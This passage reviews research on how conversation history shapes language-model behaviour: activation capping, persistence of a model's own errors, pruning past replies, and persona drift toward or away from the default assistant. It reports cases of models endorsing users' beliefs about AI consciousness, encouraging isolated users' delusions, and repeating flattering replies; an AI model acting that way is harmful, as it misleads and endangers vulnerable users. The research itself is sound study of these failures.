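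They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the threshold near the average for default replies. When they replayed the user messages from several troubling conversations, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's beliefs about AI consciousness, and both models encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people. These individual cases don't show how often capping would help in ordinary conversations.

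The cap hardly changed scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved them slightly. However, the researchers used the same tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the cap probably harms performance more than they measured. None of the tests involved fiction or role-play, where a model may need to move away from the Assistant. A cap would presumably also weaken the effect of a system prompt that asks for an unusual character.

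### The model's own replies as cues

The text a model has already written can preserve or undermine an instruction's effect. In another of Xiang's experiments, models wrote freely after prompts in different languages. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m. But when the later text was the same for both prompts, the internal trace of the language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. The language probably remained identifiable in the freely written text because the prompt influenced the first words and each word then cued the next.

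Mistakes can persist in the same way. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "Roger" three times in a row and left out a required handoff to another controller. When the real replies replaced its earlier ones, it gave the handoff correctly. Each "Roger" acted as another example in the prompt, like the persona examples that accumulate during in-context learning. But this happened only with the most detailed prompt. With less detailed prompts, the nine models did as well with their own replies as with the real ones.

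*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates this effect from the effect of length by varying the proportion of errors in a model's earlier turns and measuring its accuracy at the same later turn. Accuracy fell over a long task even when the history contained no errors, and fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as the task grew longer, but were no less affected by their own earlier errors.

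The content of the earlier reply also matters. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question fixed and varied Llama-3.1's previous reply. A refusal or a flattering reply made the same behaviour more likely the next time, but a reply with invented facts had a much weaker effect of this kind.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of their errors repeated one of those answers, even though the experimenters had picked them at random. That percentage is less striking for conversations that contained several different wrong answers, because each question had only three wrong options.

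### What happens when past replies are removed?

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether models need their past replies at all. They took real conversations from public chat logs and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the later messages with different parts of the history removed. GPT-5 compared each answer with one based on the full history:

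- **One-sentence summaries of past replies:** often as good as the full history or better, with replies about 25% shorter.
- **Only the latest exchange:** often about as good.
- **Only the user's messages:** slightly worse in quality, but equally on topic.
- **No history:** much worse.

This is partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. The past replies in the main experiment also came from the logs, so the models were mostly reading another model's replies. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, keeping only the user's messages often worked as well as keeping the whole conversation.

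They also found errors that came from earlier replies in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns. In the most common kind, which they call intent override, the model continues with the content or style of an earlier reply when the user has asked for something new. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, it wrote another version instead. In another case, a user switched methods of plotting data, and the model kept a setting from the first method.

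To check whether length caused the errors, the researchers replaced the past replies with unrelated text of the same length. Every error they retested from the three most common categories disappeared, which shows that a long history alone doesn't reproduce these particular errors. But this result was almost certain, because a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in the prompt. Some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history.

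Removing models' past replies from the prompt also recovered some of the accuracy they lost when a user revealed a maths problem one piece at a time instead of all at once. In these conversations, models tended to guess the missing details and then rely on their guesses.

Shortening the history can remove information the model still needs. A system that retrieves only past messages on the current topic can lose an instruction meant for the whole conversation. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, the score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95 when the system stopped storing such instructions separately. An agent that edits files or runs programs can also need a record of its mistakes. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cites an experiment in which deleting a failed step made an agent more likely to repeat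 it.

### Back to the default, or away from it?

Studies have found drift in both directions. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that models drifted back toward their default. They used system prompts to give seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans.

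The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and the replies became more like those of the same model with no persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies had fallen by 41%. The personas faded less in larger models, but the fading was still significant in the largest.

The personas faded faster in conversations about ordinary tasks than in interviews, even after the researchers controlled for length, so dilution can't explain the difference. The questions and the model's answers in an interview keep supplying cues for the character, whereas a request for a recipe cues the usual assistant.

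However, past replies in character may not be enough to keep a model in persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a model returning to the default assistant when the persona was removed from the system prompt but remained in the conversation.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models can depart from their usual assistant style after long coding sessions. They copied a real session at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might now choose Python. A judge scored how closely the replies kept to that style, from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.3 lower after the session than after meaningless text of the same length.

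The shift appeared at the earliest points and didn't build steadily, so it isn't a gradual loss of the default. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, which suggests that models respond to the general character of the material. Most of the models were given a session written by Claude, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to text they had written themselves.

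The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, the scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the average shift. Differences between models were more consistent. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly shifted.

This may be consistent with the finding that coding keeps a model near the Assistant, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during coding help, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also a much smaller change than encouraging a user's delusions.

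The direction of drift depends partly on where the model starts. A system prompt that assigns a persona moves the model away from its default behavior, so the model tends to return to that default as the prompt loses influence. A model with no assigned persona starts at its default and can only drift away from it. The prompt's loss of influence doesn't explain this second kind of drift, which must come from other text in the conversation.

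Repeating the instruction can help with either kind. In *DIAL* (2026), a model was trained to express whichever trait a line of text named. When the line appeared only in the first turn, the model stopped expressing the trait from the second turn on. Ding and colleagues restored the usual assistant style in nearly every model with a single exchange of about 78 tokens. But that exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which all but answered a question about its favourite language. On other instructions about format, an exchange with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well.
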